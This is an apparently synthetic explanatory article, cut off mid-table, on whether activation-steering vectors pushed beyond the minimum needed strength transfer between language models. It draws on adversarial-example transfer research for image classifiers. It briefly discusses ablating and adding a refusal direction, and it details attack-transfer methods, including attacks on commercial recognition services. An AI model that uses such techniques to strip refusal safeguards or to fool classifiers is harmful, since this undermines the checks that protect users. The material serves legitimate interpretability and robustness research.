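# Do Overshooting Activation Interventions Transfer Across Fine-Tunes and Model Families?

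## What an activation intervention is and what it means to overshoot

An activation intervention changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers use these interventions to study how models work and to adjust their behaviour, for example to make a model more truthful or more likely to refuse a request. They usually develop an intervention in one model, and it may not work in another. In image classification, altered images that fool one classifier by a wide margin, known as high-confidence adversarial examples, often fool other classifiers more reliably than images that barely fool the first. If language models behaved the same way, making an intervention stronger than the original model requires would make it more likely to work in untested models.

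### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a series of layers, also called blocks. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, has 32. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, usually a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the activations. The model uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations for each text.

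Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through the residual stream. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer uses the current vector to compute an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward output, which processes each token separately, and adds both to the vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore defines the residual-stream vector at a layer as the embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Because the stream is a running sum, an experimenter can add another vector to it, and the later layers process the altered sum as they would any other.

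### Adding a vector

The experimenter needs a direction to add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the usual recipe. Take one set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour or concept and another set that do not, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. Average each set to get μ₊ and μ₋. The steering vector is the difference,

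v = μ₊ − μ₋,

and the intervention replaces each activation h by

h ← h + αv,

where α is the intervention strength. In their illustration the two sets are safe and malicious prompts about code, and adding v moves the model's response to a new request towards caution. The recipe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the widely held but unproven idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

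In a toy model with two numbers per activation, let μ₊ = (4, 5) and μ₋ = (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and its unit vector is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt gives h = (2, 1), whose component along v̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Suppose the later layers produce the behaviour once that component reaches 3. Adding αv raises the component by 5α, so α = 0.2 is just enough, and it moves the activation to (2.6, 1.8). Using α = 1 moves the activation to (5, 5), where the component is 7. Both values of α produce the behaviour, but α = 1 moves the activation five times as far as necessary.

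In real models, α means little by itself because its effect depends on the lengths of v and the activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) notes that researchers typically normalise v to make strengths comparable between vectors. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) express every push as a multiple of the typical activation length in the model they are steering. Even this scaling does not make strengths interchangeable between models. Sadeghi and Becker also scale by activation length, but they used a reference strength of 0.1 for a Llama and a Qwen model and 0.01 for a Gemma model.

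### Removing a direction

Directional ablation works by subtraction. Given a unit vector r̂, it removes the component of the activation that lies along r̂:

h ← h − (h · r̂) r̂.

With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. Much of the interest in ablation concerns the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests and influences whether a model refuses.

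Plain ablation has no strength setting. It subtracts whatever component the activation has, so a second subtraction changes nothing. *MidSteer* (2026) adds a strength setting by multiplying the subtracted term by a number β. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary erasure, and β = 2 reverses the sign of the component, which replaces the concept with its opposite. In the toy model, β = 2 gives (−0.4, −2.2) and a component of −2. When β is above 2, the opposite concept comes out more strongly than the original did. Plain ablation cannot overshoot, so the question of overshooting applies first to added vectors.

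### Strength beyond what is needed

An added vector overshoots when its strength α exceeds α\*, the minimum strength that changes the behaviour in the source model (the model in which the experimenter found the vector). The ratio α/α\* measures the overshoot, and was 5 in the toy example.

Finding α\* in a real model requires deciding what counts as a change, since behaviour is measured as a rate over many prompts. Armstrong and colleagues add a model's own refusal direction while it answers harmless prompts, try five strengths, and define α\* as the smallest at which the model refuses at least half of the prompts. That was 0.1 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.8for Llama 3.1 8B. A strength just sufficient for the Llama model would therefore be eight times the measured threshold for the larger Gemma, even in units adjusted for activation length. In the simplified transformer that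 Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the context, so a single α can be too large for one prompt and too small for another. There is also a limit to how far α can usefully be raised, because a large enough push degrades the output altogether.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) report an overshoot that they measured differently. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on sets of factual questions. One set contained only questions the original model could already answer, and another contained only questions it could not. Training on unfamiliar facts damaged recall of familiar ones. The Llama model trained on familiar facts answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly, while the one trained on unfamiliar facts answered 17.8%. They then tried to repair the damaged models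 by pushing activations along single directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of candidate directions. For each promising direction, they tried fifteen strengths and kept the best. The most effective direction in Llama raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared the length of each of the best pushes with the distance between the average activations of the two fine-tunes, which is roughly how far training on unfamiliar facts had displaced the model. For the twelve directions they report, four per model, the pushes averaged between 1.93 and 4.09 times that distance. The extra length did not appear to harm knowledge recovery, and all twelve directions still raised accuracy on a separate test set. They tentatively suggest that later layers correct an imprecise push.

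They attribute the overshoot to their unit of strength, which they had calibrated on general instructions instead of the test questions. This can explain only part of it, because by their own figures the search also covered pushes about a quarter as long as the displacement, yet it selected pushes two to four times as long. Three of the twelve selected pushes were at the top of the permitted range, so the true optimum for those may be even longer.

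The longest of the four pushes gave the largest gain in Llama but the smallest in Gemma, so longer pushes are not always better. The experiment also departs from the definition above because it measured overshoot against the fine-tuning displacement and did not measure the smallest effective strength. Dimakopoulos and colleagues tuned every strength in the model where they applied it, so their overshoot results are not evidence about transfer. They do show that a model can tolerate a push well past an obvious stopping point and even perform best there.

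### Four cases of transfer

Transfer means taking an intervention from the source model and applying it to a receiver model. How plausible that is depends on what the two models have in common.

| Source and receiver | Common starting weights | Can the vector be copied as it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its fine-tune | Yes | Yes |
| Two fine-tunes of one base model | Yes, through the base | Yes |
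| Separately trained models of equal width | No | It fits, but the coordinates need not correspond |
| Models of different architecture | No | Usually not, because the widths differ |

A base model and the models fine-tuned from it form a lineage. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) covers the first two cases by swapping vectors among Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version and its mathematics version, which all have the same width and depth. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are an example of the third case. Both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a vector from one fits into the other, but the models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth number to mean the same thing in both. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B fall into the fourth case because their activations differ in width, even though they belong to the same model family.

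Direct transfer copies the steering vector from the source model to the receiver unchanged, while mapped transfer first translates it into the receiver's activation space. Experimenters run the same texts through both models and fit a map that predicts the receiver's activations from the source's. Sadeghi and Becker fit h_B ≈ M h_A + b on neutral text, where h_A is the source's activation and h_B is the receiver's. A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so b cancels and the translated vector is Mv.

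Sadeghi and Becker rescale the translated vector to unit length and then choose the strength in the receiver, as do Armstrong and colleagues. This transfers only the vector's direction, so the rescaling removes any overshoot from the source. For overshoot to transfer, the experimenter has to translate the whole product αv and preserve its length.

### Measuring success

A carried vector may do little because it transferred badly, or because the receiver is hard to steer with any vector. Dividing by the effect of the receiver's own vector separates the two:

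relative gain = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_own − E_0).

Here E is the experiment's score, such as accuracy or refusal rate, and E_0 is the score without intervention. If a receiver scores 40% without intervention, 60% with its own vector and 55% with a carried one, the relative gain is 15/20, or 0.75. Zero means the carried vector had no effect, a negative value means it made the score worse, and values above 1 are possible. Armstrong and colleagues call this quantity recovery, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* normalises its scores in the same way.

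The ratio becomes erratic when the receiver's own vector has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out receivers whose own direction raised refusal of harmless prompts by less than 30 points. A fair test also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model somehow.

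### Does extra strength help in the receiver?

We can add a receiver to the toy model. The same prompt also gives h = (2, 1) there, but the behaviour appears only once the first number reaches 4. The push that was just enough in the source, α = 0.2, raises that number to 2.6, so it fails in the receiver. At α = 1 the number reaches 5 and the behaviour appears. Overshooting in the source therefore makes the intervention work in this receiver, although it would not help in a receiver that did not respond to v at all. The open question is whether real pairs of models resemble this one often enough that extra strength in the source makes success in the receiver more likely.

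As of December 2026, no published experiment on language models appears to vary both the source's overshoot and the receiver. The closest is by Armstrong and colleagues, who used linear maps to transfer refusal directions among eleven models from five families. They fitted one map on ordinary questions only and another on those questions plus unlabelled prompts of the kind used to define the direction. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused at each strength, averaged over ten receivers.

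| Strength in the receiver | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own direction | 2 | 9 | 27 | 66 | 88 | 74 |
| Carried, map with related prompts | 2 | 10 | 28 | 67 | 80 | 67 |
| Carried, map from ordinary questions | 2 | 7 | 21 | 45 | 62 | 53 |
| Random source direction, carried | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

More strength helps up to 0.8 and hurts after that, for both the receiver's own direction and the carried ones. In the third row, a direction carried through the poorer map produced 62% refusal at 0.8, close to the 66% that the receiver's own direction produced at 0.4, so doubling the strength made up for most of what the translation had lost. But the relative gain, calculated from the table, stays between 0.67 and 0.76 at all five strengths, so more strength increased the carried direction's effect without making it a better substitute for the receiver's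 own.

These are averages from a single random draw, over receivers whose thresholds differ eightfold, so individual pairs could have quite different curves. More importantly, Armstrong and colleagues set the strength in the receiver. Their results show how receivers respond to a stronger intervention, but not whether a vector that far exceeds the source's threshold is more likely to work in the receiver than one that barely exceeds it.

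Other experiments come less close to testing this. Agarwal (2026), summarised in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models at nine strengths. The headline figure uses only the best positive strength for each pair, so it discards the comparison between strengths. Translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0% and the receivers' own vectors 68.0%, against a baseline of 65.7%. The difference between the two kinds of vector was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Sadeghi and Becker found that carried vectors for truthfulness and sentiment achieved 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own. They compared all vectors at the same side effect, an equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. That is a sensible way to compare directions, but it holds constant the side effect that overshooting would change.

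In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered an instruction-tuned model with a direction for cognitive bias and report that the same direction worked poorly in a sibling trained for reasoning. They tested only one strength, so we can't tell whether the direction no longer matters in the sibling or just needs to be applied more strongly.

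## Image classifiers: when high-confidence adversarial examples transfer better

The question of overshooting comes from research on image classifiers. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each possible class, such as the digits 0 to 9. In the early 2010s researchers noticed that changing an image too slightly for a person to see can make a classifier give the wrong answer. They called the altered image an adversarial example and noticed that other classifiers often misclassify it too, including ones trained on different images.

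### The margin parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to control how decisively an adversarial example fools the source model. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the logit of class i for image x, and let t be the wrong class that the experimenter wants. Their method searches for the change δ to the pixels that minimises

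‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term, ‖δ‖², keeps the change small by penalizing its squared length. The constant c sets the weight on fooling the classifier, and the method looks for the smallest c that succeeds. Inside f, the inner maximum is the logit of the top rival to class t. Subtracting t's logit gives the rival's lead, which turns negative once t is ahead. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. Once t leads by κ, a larger lead would lengthen the change without lowering f, so the search stops there.

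Suppose an altered picture of a 7 gives class 1 a logit of 9, class 7 a logit of 6, and every other class less, so class 1 leads by 3. With κ = 0, f is already at its minimum, 0, and the search shrinks the change to the picture until class 1 barely wins. With κ = 20, f is −3 and can still fall to −20, so the search keeps widening the lead. A lead of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 for a 1 over a 7, and a lead of 20 to odds of about 485 million to 1.

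Setting κ = 0 therefore gives a push that is just sufficient, and a larger κ overshoots. We can roughly convert κ into the overshoot ratio used earlier for activations. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the wrong class rises almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. If its lead over the correct class also changes linearly, and the correct class starts 10 ahead, then reaching κ = 20 takes a push three times as long as the minimum, which is an overshoot ratio of 3.

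### The original transfer test

To test whether a larger margin helps adversarial examples transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each on half of the training images. They made adversarial examples against one network, with the margin κ set between 0 and 40, and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 to about κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%.

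Their main purpose was to test a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same size to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, using a modified final step that makes the second network's logits about a hundred times larger. The resulting probabilities are so extreme that the gradients used by earlier attacks round to zero. Those attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against ordinary networks and 0.5% against distilled ones. High-margin examples made on an ordinary network still fooled the distilled one, because making them didn't require the distilled network's gradients. But transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, twice the margin needed for an ordinary receiver.

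A plausible reason is that fooling the distilled network takes a slightly larger change to the image. When Carlini and Wagner attacked networks directly on MNIST, the smallest successful changes averaged 2.2 in length for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one.

This is strong evidence that margin affects transfer, but the conditions were very favourable. The two ordinary networks had the same architecture and learned the same easy task from the same pool of images.

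### Why a longer push can fool more models

Suppose s measures how far we have pushed an image in some direction. The original image is at s = 0, and the source model switches to the wrong class at s = 1. Five other classifiers trained for the same task switch at different points: 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9. A push of 1.01 fools the source model but only two of the other five. A push of 1.6 fools four, and a push of 2 fools all of them. The longer push works on more classifiers because it crosses more of their decision boundaries, even though it contains no extra information about the other classifiers.

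In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) argue for a larger margin because popular attack software changes the image as little as possible. The result is so close to the source model's decision boundary that a slightly different boundary can undo the attack.

In this picture, the transfer rate for a push of a given size is the share of receivers whose boundary is closer than the push reaches. If the boundaries are spread evenly over some range of distances, the rate rises in a straight line as the push grows, then flattens once the push passes the farthest boundary. Carlini and Wagner found a curve of this shape.

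The picture also depends on every receiver responding to the direction in the same sense as the source and switching its answer only once. A classifier that does not respond to the direction will never switch, however long the push. One that gives the wrong answer only between s = 1.2 and s = 1.8 will be fooled by a push of 1.6 but not by a push of 2.

### Different architectures and harder tasks

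Li and colleagues tested the argument on networks that detect manipulated photographs. Earlier work had found that adversarial examples rarely transfer between such detectors. Li and colleagues trained three architectures, the shallow BSnet and the deeper BC+net and VGGnet, each on one of two photograph collections. They then modified four existing attacks to continue until the wrong class led by a chosen margin.

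The table shows their results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on detectors of median filtering (a kind of smoothing) and of resizing. The last column uses their reported signal-to-noise ratios to estimate how many times longer the vector of pixel changes was at the largest margin than at zero margin.

| Detector | Source → receiver | Training photographs | Transfer at zero margin | Transfer at largest margin | Growth in pixel change |
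|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | VGGnet → VGGnet | Different | 0.4% | 91.6% | 5× |
| Filtering | VGGnet → BSnet | Same | 8.4% | 91.2% | 11× |
| Filtering | BSnet → BC+net | Same | 0.2% | 83.6% | 22× |
| Resizing | BSnet → BC+net | Same | 0.4% | 80.4% | 52× |
| Resizing | VGGnet → VGGnet | Different | 5.6% | 65.2% | 20× |
| Resizing | VGGnet → BSnet | Same | 1.2% | 64.4% | 92× |
| Resizing | BSnet → BSnet | Different | 9.8% | 39.2% | 13× |
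| Resizing | BSnet → BC+net | Different | 0.8% | 17.0% | 97× |

A larger margin improved transfer in every row of the table, often by a lot. Between VGGnets trained on different photographs, the gain ranged from about 60 to over 90 percentage points, depending on the attack and the detector. Most of these changes to the images were more than ten times as large as needed to fool the source model, although Li and colleagues judged the image quality acceptable.

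The exceptions match the two ways the one-dimensional picture can fail. In the fourth row, transfer rose from 82.4% at a margin of 50 to 85.2% at 80, then fell to 80.4% at 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had crossed the receiver's boundary twice and ended up back in the correct class. When they reversed that pair, with BC+net as the source and BSnet as the receiver, transfer never rose above roughly 20% at any margin they tried. They attribute this to BC+net's gradients, which had almost vanished and so left little signal for the attack to use.

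Margin mattered much less in the largest laboratory comparison. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured transfer for all 306 ordered pairs. They varied κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack and in a related attack, EAD-L1. Raising κ improved transfer for EAD-L1 and slightly improved it for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but both transferred far less well than I-FGSM, a simpler attack with no margin parameter. I-FGSM takes a fixed number of steps, each changing every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

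Their transfer rates may understate the benefit of a high κ. They divided by all attacked images, including those that failed to fool even the source model, and such failures became common as κ rose. An attack that fools the source model less often would therefore have a low transfer rate even if its successful examples transferred well.

The choice of models made a larger difference. I-FGSM examples transferred almost 100% of the time between networks of different depths within the same design (DenseNet, ResNet or VGG), but often far less well to other designs. Examples made on VGG networks were an exception and transferred well to all the other models. Transfer was again not always symmetric. Examples made on VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not work very well on VGG.

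### A margin of 20 does not mean the same thing in every model

Part of the disagreement between these results comes from measuring margins in logits. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten leaves its answers unchanged but makes every margin ten times larger. Su and colleagues found that a small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was among the most vulnerable of the 18 when judged by the size of the change needed to fool it. Yet attacks on it at κ = 40 almost never reached the required margin, because the usual range of the logits differs between networks.

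The same problem appears in Li and colleagues' results. With VGGnet as the source and BSnet as the receiver for the filtering task, a margin of 12 gave 50.6% transfer and a margin of 13 gave 91.2%. The extra unit of margin roughly doubled the length of the pixel change. With BSnet as the source, margins had to go up to 100 to get a comparable result.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether high-confidence adversarial examples transfer better to image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose architecture and training data they did not know. They generated 36,000 examples from 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack. For each example, they measured the source model's margin both as the gap between the two leading logits (κ) and as the gap between the corresponding probabilities. In a regression, the probability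 gap predicted success on the services (p = 0.002), but the logit gap did not (p = 0.303). They also raised κ directly in Carlini and Wagner's attack. For one source model, raising it from 60 to 200 did not improve success against Amazon's service, and about a quarter of the attacks no longer reached the required margin.

The probability gap cannot exceed 1, which may explain why it tracked transfer better. With two classes in contention, a logit gap of 5 already gives probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007, and logit gaps of 60 and 200 both give a probability gap of practically 1. If confidence helps at first and then stops helping, a bounded measure will track transfer better than an unbounded one. Mao and colleagues also pooled examples from source models with different logit scales, which would obscure any relationship between κ and success.

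This can't be the full explanation, because transfer between Carlini and Wagner's MNIST networks kept rising from κ = 5 to κ = 20, even though the probabilities hardly change over that range. The useful range of margins seems to depend on the pair of models and the task, and neither measure predicts it.

### Margin or size?

A larger margin usually requires a larger change to the image, so an experiment that raises κ also raises the size of the change. Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 across their attacks between the length of the change and the rate at which the services misclassified the image. The correlation between the largest change to any single pixel and that rate was at most 0.41.

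They then tried an attack that used no gradients. They shifted every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and drew new random patterns until one fooled the source model or they had tried 1,000. The second row of the table gives the average for all their attacks that used ResNet source models.

| Misclassification rate | Google | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern that fools the source | 39.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 25.4% |
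| Average of the ResNet-based attacks | 23.2% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 6.4% |

The random patterns did better on all four services, so some of the apparent transfer may be general disruption. In steering experiments, random vectors of matching length control for this effect.

Transfer evidently depends on the direction of the pixel changes as well as their length. Li and colleagues compared their high-margin attacks with DI²-FGSM, which improves transfer by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step. Between detectors of added noise that shared an architecture but were trained on different photograph collections, DI²-FGSM transferred 21.4% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack with a margin of 40 transferred 95.4% of the time, with pixel changes less than half as long.

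### Direction and the choice of source model

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula that separates length from direction. Let ℓ be the receiver's loss, a number that grows as the receiver moves towards a wrong answer, and let g be its gradient, the direction in pixel space in which ℓ grows fastest. If the loss is close to linear, a change δ raises it by about δ · g. The attacker doesn't know g, but does know the source's gradient ĝ, and so moves the image a distance ε along ĝ. The increase in the receiver's loss is then

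Δℓ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · cos θ · ‖g‖,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The effect on the receiver is the product of the length of the push, the alignment of the two models and the receiver's own sensitivity. Overshooting increases only ε. If the cosine is 0.5, a push twice as long makes up for the misalignment, and if it is 0.1, the push has to be ten times as long, by which point the linear approximation may have broken down. At zero no length is enough, and when the cosine is negative a longer push makes the receiver more likely to answer correctly.

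Demontis and colleagues tested this on several kinds of classifier, using handwritten 8s and 9s and a collection of Android apps that included malware. Transferred attacks came closer to matching the effect of direct attacks when the two models' gradients were better aligned. The experiments provide little evidence about margin itself, because the researchers assumed its benefit and always sought the highest confidence possible within a fixed limit on perturbation length.

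They also found that attacks made on simpler models transferred better. For each kind of classifier, they trained one version with strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, and one with weak regularisation. In the digit experiments, attacks made on the strongly regularised version transferred better on average, even when it was trained on only a fifth of the data. Their explanation is that a complex model's loss has many dips and bumps that depend on its particular training set, and an attack that exploits one of them is unlikely to work on another model.

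Later results complicate this advice. Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and found that the 16-layer VGG network was a better source than the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions, by about 8 percentage points. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. A small amount made a model a better source, but a large amount made it a worse one, even though the large amount gave the smoother model. They argue that adversarial training makes a model's gradients more stable but less similar to those of ordinary models, and that the loss of similarity eventually outweighs the gain in stability.

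Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had found the same pattern and proposed an explanation based on the features that classifiers learn. A feature is a quantity that the classifier computes from the image and uses to choose a class, and a robust feature stays informative when someone makes small adversarial changes to the pixels. They proposed that different classifiers tend to learn the same robust features but different selections of non-robust ones. To test this, they rebuilt test images so that only the features of one chosen classifier were useful for recognising them, and gave the images to an ordinary classifier. It recognised 58.3% of the images built from another ordinary classifier's features and 79.9% of those built from a slightly robust classifier's features.

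Springer and colleagues then made adversarial examples on source models with different amounts of robustness, keeping the same limit on perturbation length. Using a slightly robust source helped a little when any wrong answer counted as success, and dramatically when the receiving model had to give one particular wrong answer. Attacks from the ordinary source were largely ineffective on this stricter test, which is the closer parallel to steering because a steering vector is also supposed to produce a particular behaviour. With the length limit fixed, transfer on the stricter test depended on the features the source model used.

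### A conditional rule for perturbed inputs

The image experiments support the view that pushing an image further past the source's boundary makes transfer more likely, provided the change moves the source and the receiver towards the same wrong class. The benefit ends once the receiver has switched or the image has gone so far that it leaves the wrong class again. The support is strongest where two networks share an architecture and a task. It is weaker between architectures, where the benefit of a larger margin ranged from very little to about 80 percentage points. For commercial services, the benefit depended on the service and on how the experimenters measured confidence.

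The main condition, a shared direction, is easier to satisfy with images than with activations. Every classifier receives the same pixels in the same order, so a change to the image is the same change for all of them. Separately trained language models don't necessarily share coordinates at their inner layers, and one model's may be a rotated version of another's. Adversarial examples are also optimised for one image at a time, whereas experimenters usually apply the same steering vector to every prompt. None of these studies compared a base model with its own fine-tunes, the pairs most likely to share internal coordinates. Experiments that perturb a classifier's inner layers instead of its pixels are more similar to activation interventions.

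## Theory: what extra strength can and cannot make up for

Simple linear algebra shows whether extra steering strength can make up for a mismatch between two language models' internal coordinates. Research on steering within a single model shows how much the strength can increase before the model's output degrades.

### Same function, different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two models that give the same output for every input but differ internally. The first turns an input x into an activation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of those numbers:

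f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second model holds the same activation in coordinates changed by an invertible matrix Q, and its weights compensate for the change:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw.

Its output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), which is the first model's output.

Because the two models agree on every input, changing the input from x to x + d has the same effect on both. Any adversarial example that fools one will therefore fool the other.

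Now suppose someone adds a vector δ to the activation instead. The first model's output becomes w · φ(x) + w · δ. If they copy the same numbers into the second model, its output becomes

w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ).

The copied push has the same effect only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. For that to hold for every push, Qᵀw must equal w, which means both models must have the same readout direction.

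The toy model from earlier shows how a copied push can fail at any strength. Its activation was (2, 1), its weights were (0.6, 0.8) and its output was 2. The push (0.6, 0.8) was just enough to raise the output to the threshold of 3. A second model could swap the two numbers in each pair and flip the sign of the new second number, giving an activation of (1, −2) and weights of (0.8, −0.6). Its output is also 2, but the copied push changes it by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and a stronger push would also change it by 0. A third model could keep the first model's numbers but flip all their signs. There the same push would lower the output from 2 to 1, and a stronger push would lower it further.

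In each case the push Q⁻¹δ works, because w̃ · Q⁻¹δ = w · δ. Mapped transfer is an attempt to estimate Q⁻¹ from data.

### Eighty times the strength

To see what happens when coordinates are unrelated, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation (or a rotation with a reflection). For a push of fixed length, the most effective direction in the source is along w itself. The transfer ratio R is the effect of that push on the receiver divided by its effect on the source:

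R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This is the cosine that appeared in the formula for image classifiers, now measured between directions in activation space.

A random rotation sends w to a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, which is therefore the variance of R. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

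E|R| ≈ √(2/πH).

For Llama 3.1 8B, with H = 4,096, this gives E|R| ≈ 0.0125. Matching the effect on the source would then take about 80 times the strength, and half the time the push would act in the wrong direction. Because R varies in both sign and size, even an 80-fold push would reach the source's effect in only about one rotation in five. A tenfold push would almost never be enough, because R would have to be at least 0.1, and by Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that R is larger than 0.1 in either direction is below 3 in a billion.

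The copied push has one part along the receiver's own direction, which produces the intended effect, and a sideways part at right angles to it. Extra strength lengthens both parts. Multiplying the strength by 1/cos θ makes the useful part as long as the push was in the source, but the sideways part then has length tan θ. The table gives all lengths as multiples of the push's length in the source.

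| Alignment, cos θ | Strength needed | Useful part | Sideways part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9.95 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 1 | 80 |

At an alignment of 0.9, 11% more strength is enough, and the sideways part of the push is about half as long as the useful part. At 0.0125, the push must be 80 times as strong, and nearly all of it is sideways. If the sideways part points in no particular direction, its typical component along any other given direction is 80/√4,096 = 1.25. The push would therefore shift the receiver along a typical unrelated direction by about as much as the original vector shifted the source along the intended one.

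These figures illustrate the geometry and do not estimate how real models behave. A random rotation is a worst case because it leaves the two models' coordinates with nothing in common. But the example is also generous, since the receiver computes exactly the same function as the source. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

### Can real transformers differ by a rotation?

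Transformers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but their residual streams also allow this kind of change. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, relies on a theorem that a transformer's weights and the activations between its blocks can be rotated without changing its output. This works because the normalisation step before each block divides an activation by its length, which rotation doesn't change. The model's learned scaling factors would break this symmetry, so they must first be merged into the neighbouring weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same symmetry to align separately trained models.

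*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the scaling factors stay where they are, models such as Llama and Qwen allow only reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. For example, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Even with this restriction, the transfer ratio of a copied vector has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1/H when the reordering and signs are random.

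Sweeney also tested a known change of coordinates, relabelling a model's coordinates and applying the same rule to its steering vectors. The vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001.

However, Sweeney found that models with a common base mostly keep the coordinates they inherit. The 0.9 row of the table is therefore a more plausible guide to such models than the last row. Separately trained models could fall anywhere between the two rows.

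Models can also differ in scale. If the receiver's activations are three times as long as the source's and its weights are a third as large, a copied push has a third of its original effect. Tripling the strength fully restores the effect, with no sideways part. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring strength in activation lengths, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) takes a similar approach. Researchers who ignore differences in scale could mistake a correction of units for a benefit of overshooting.

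### How strength changes the next word

Real models do not follow the assumption used so far, that the output keeps rising in proportion to the push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what happens as strength grows in a simplified language model that they could analyse exactly.

Their model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the next-token logits. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, and that every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all other contexts. They also assume that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities match the training data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages.

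Under these assumptions, the logits for a context are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a constant. Adding αv therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the target concept minus its average in the contexts without it. The steered probability is

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z)).

An invented model has three possible next words. After a neutral context, "report" has a probability of 80%, "happy" 18% and "ecstatic" 2%. After a joyful context, the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. Steering the neutral context towards joy gives the following results.

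| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "report" | 80% | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
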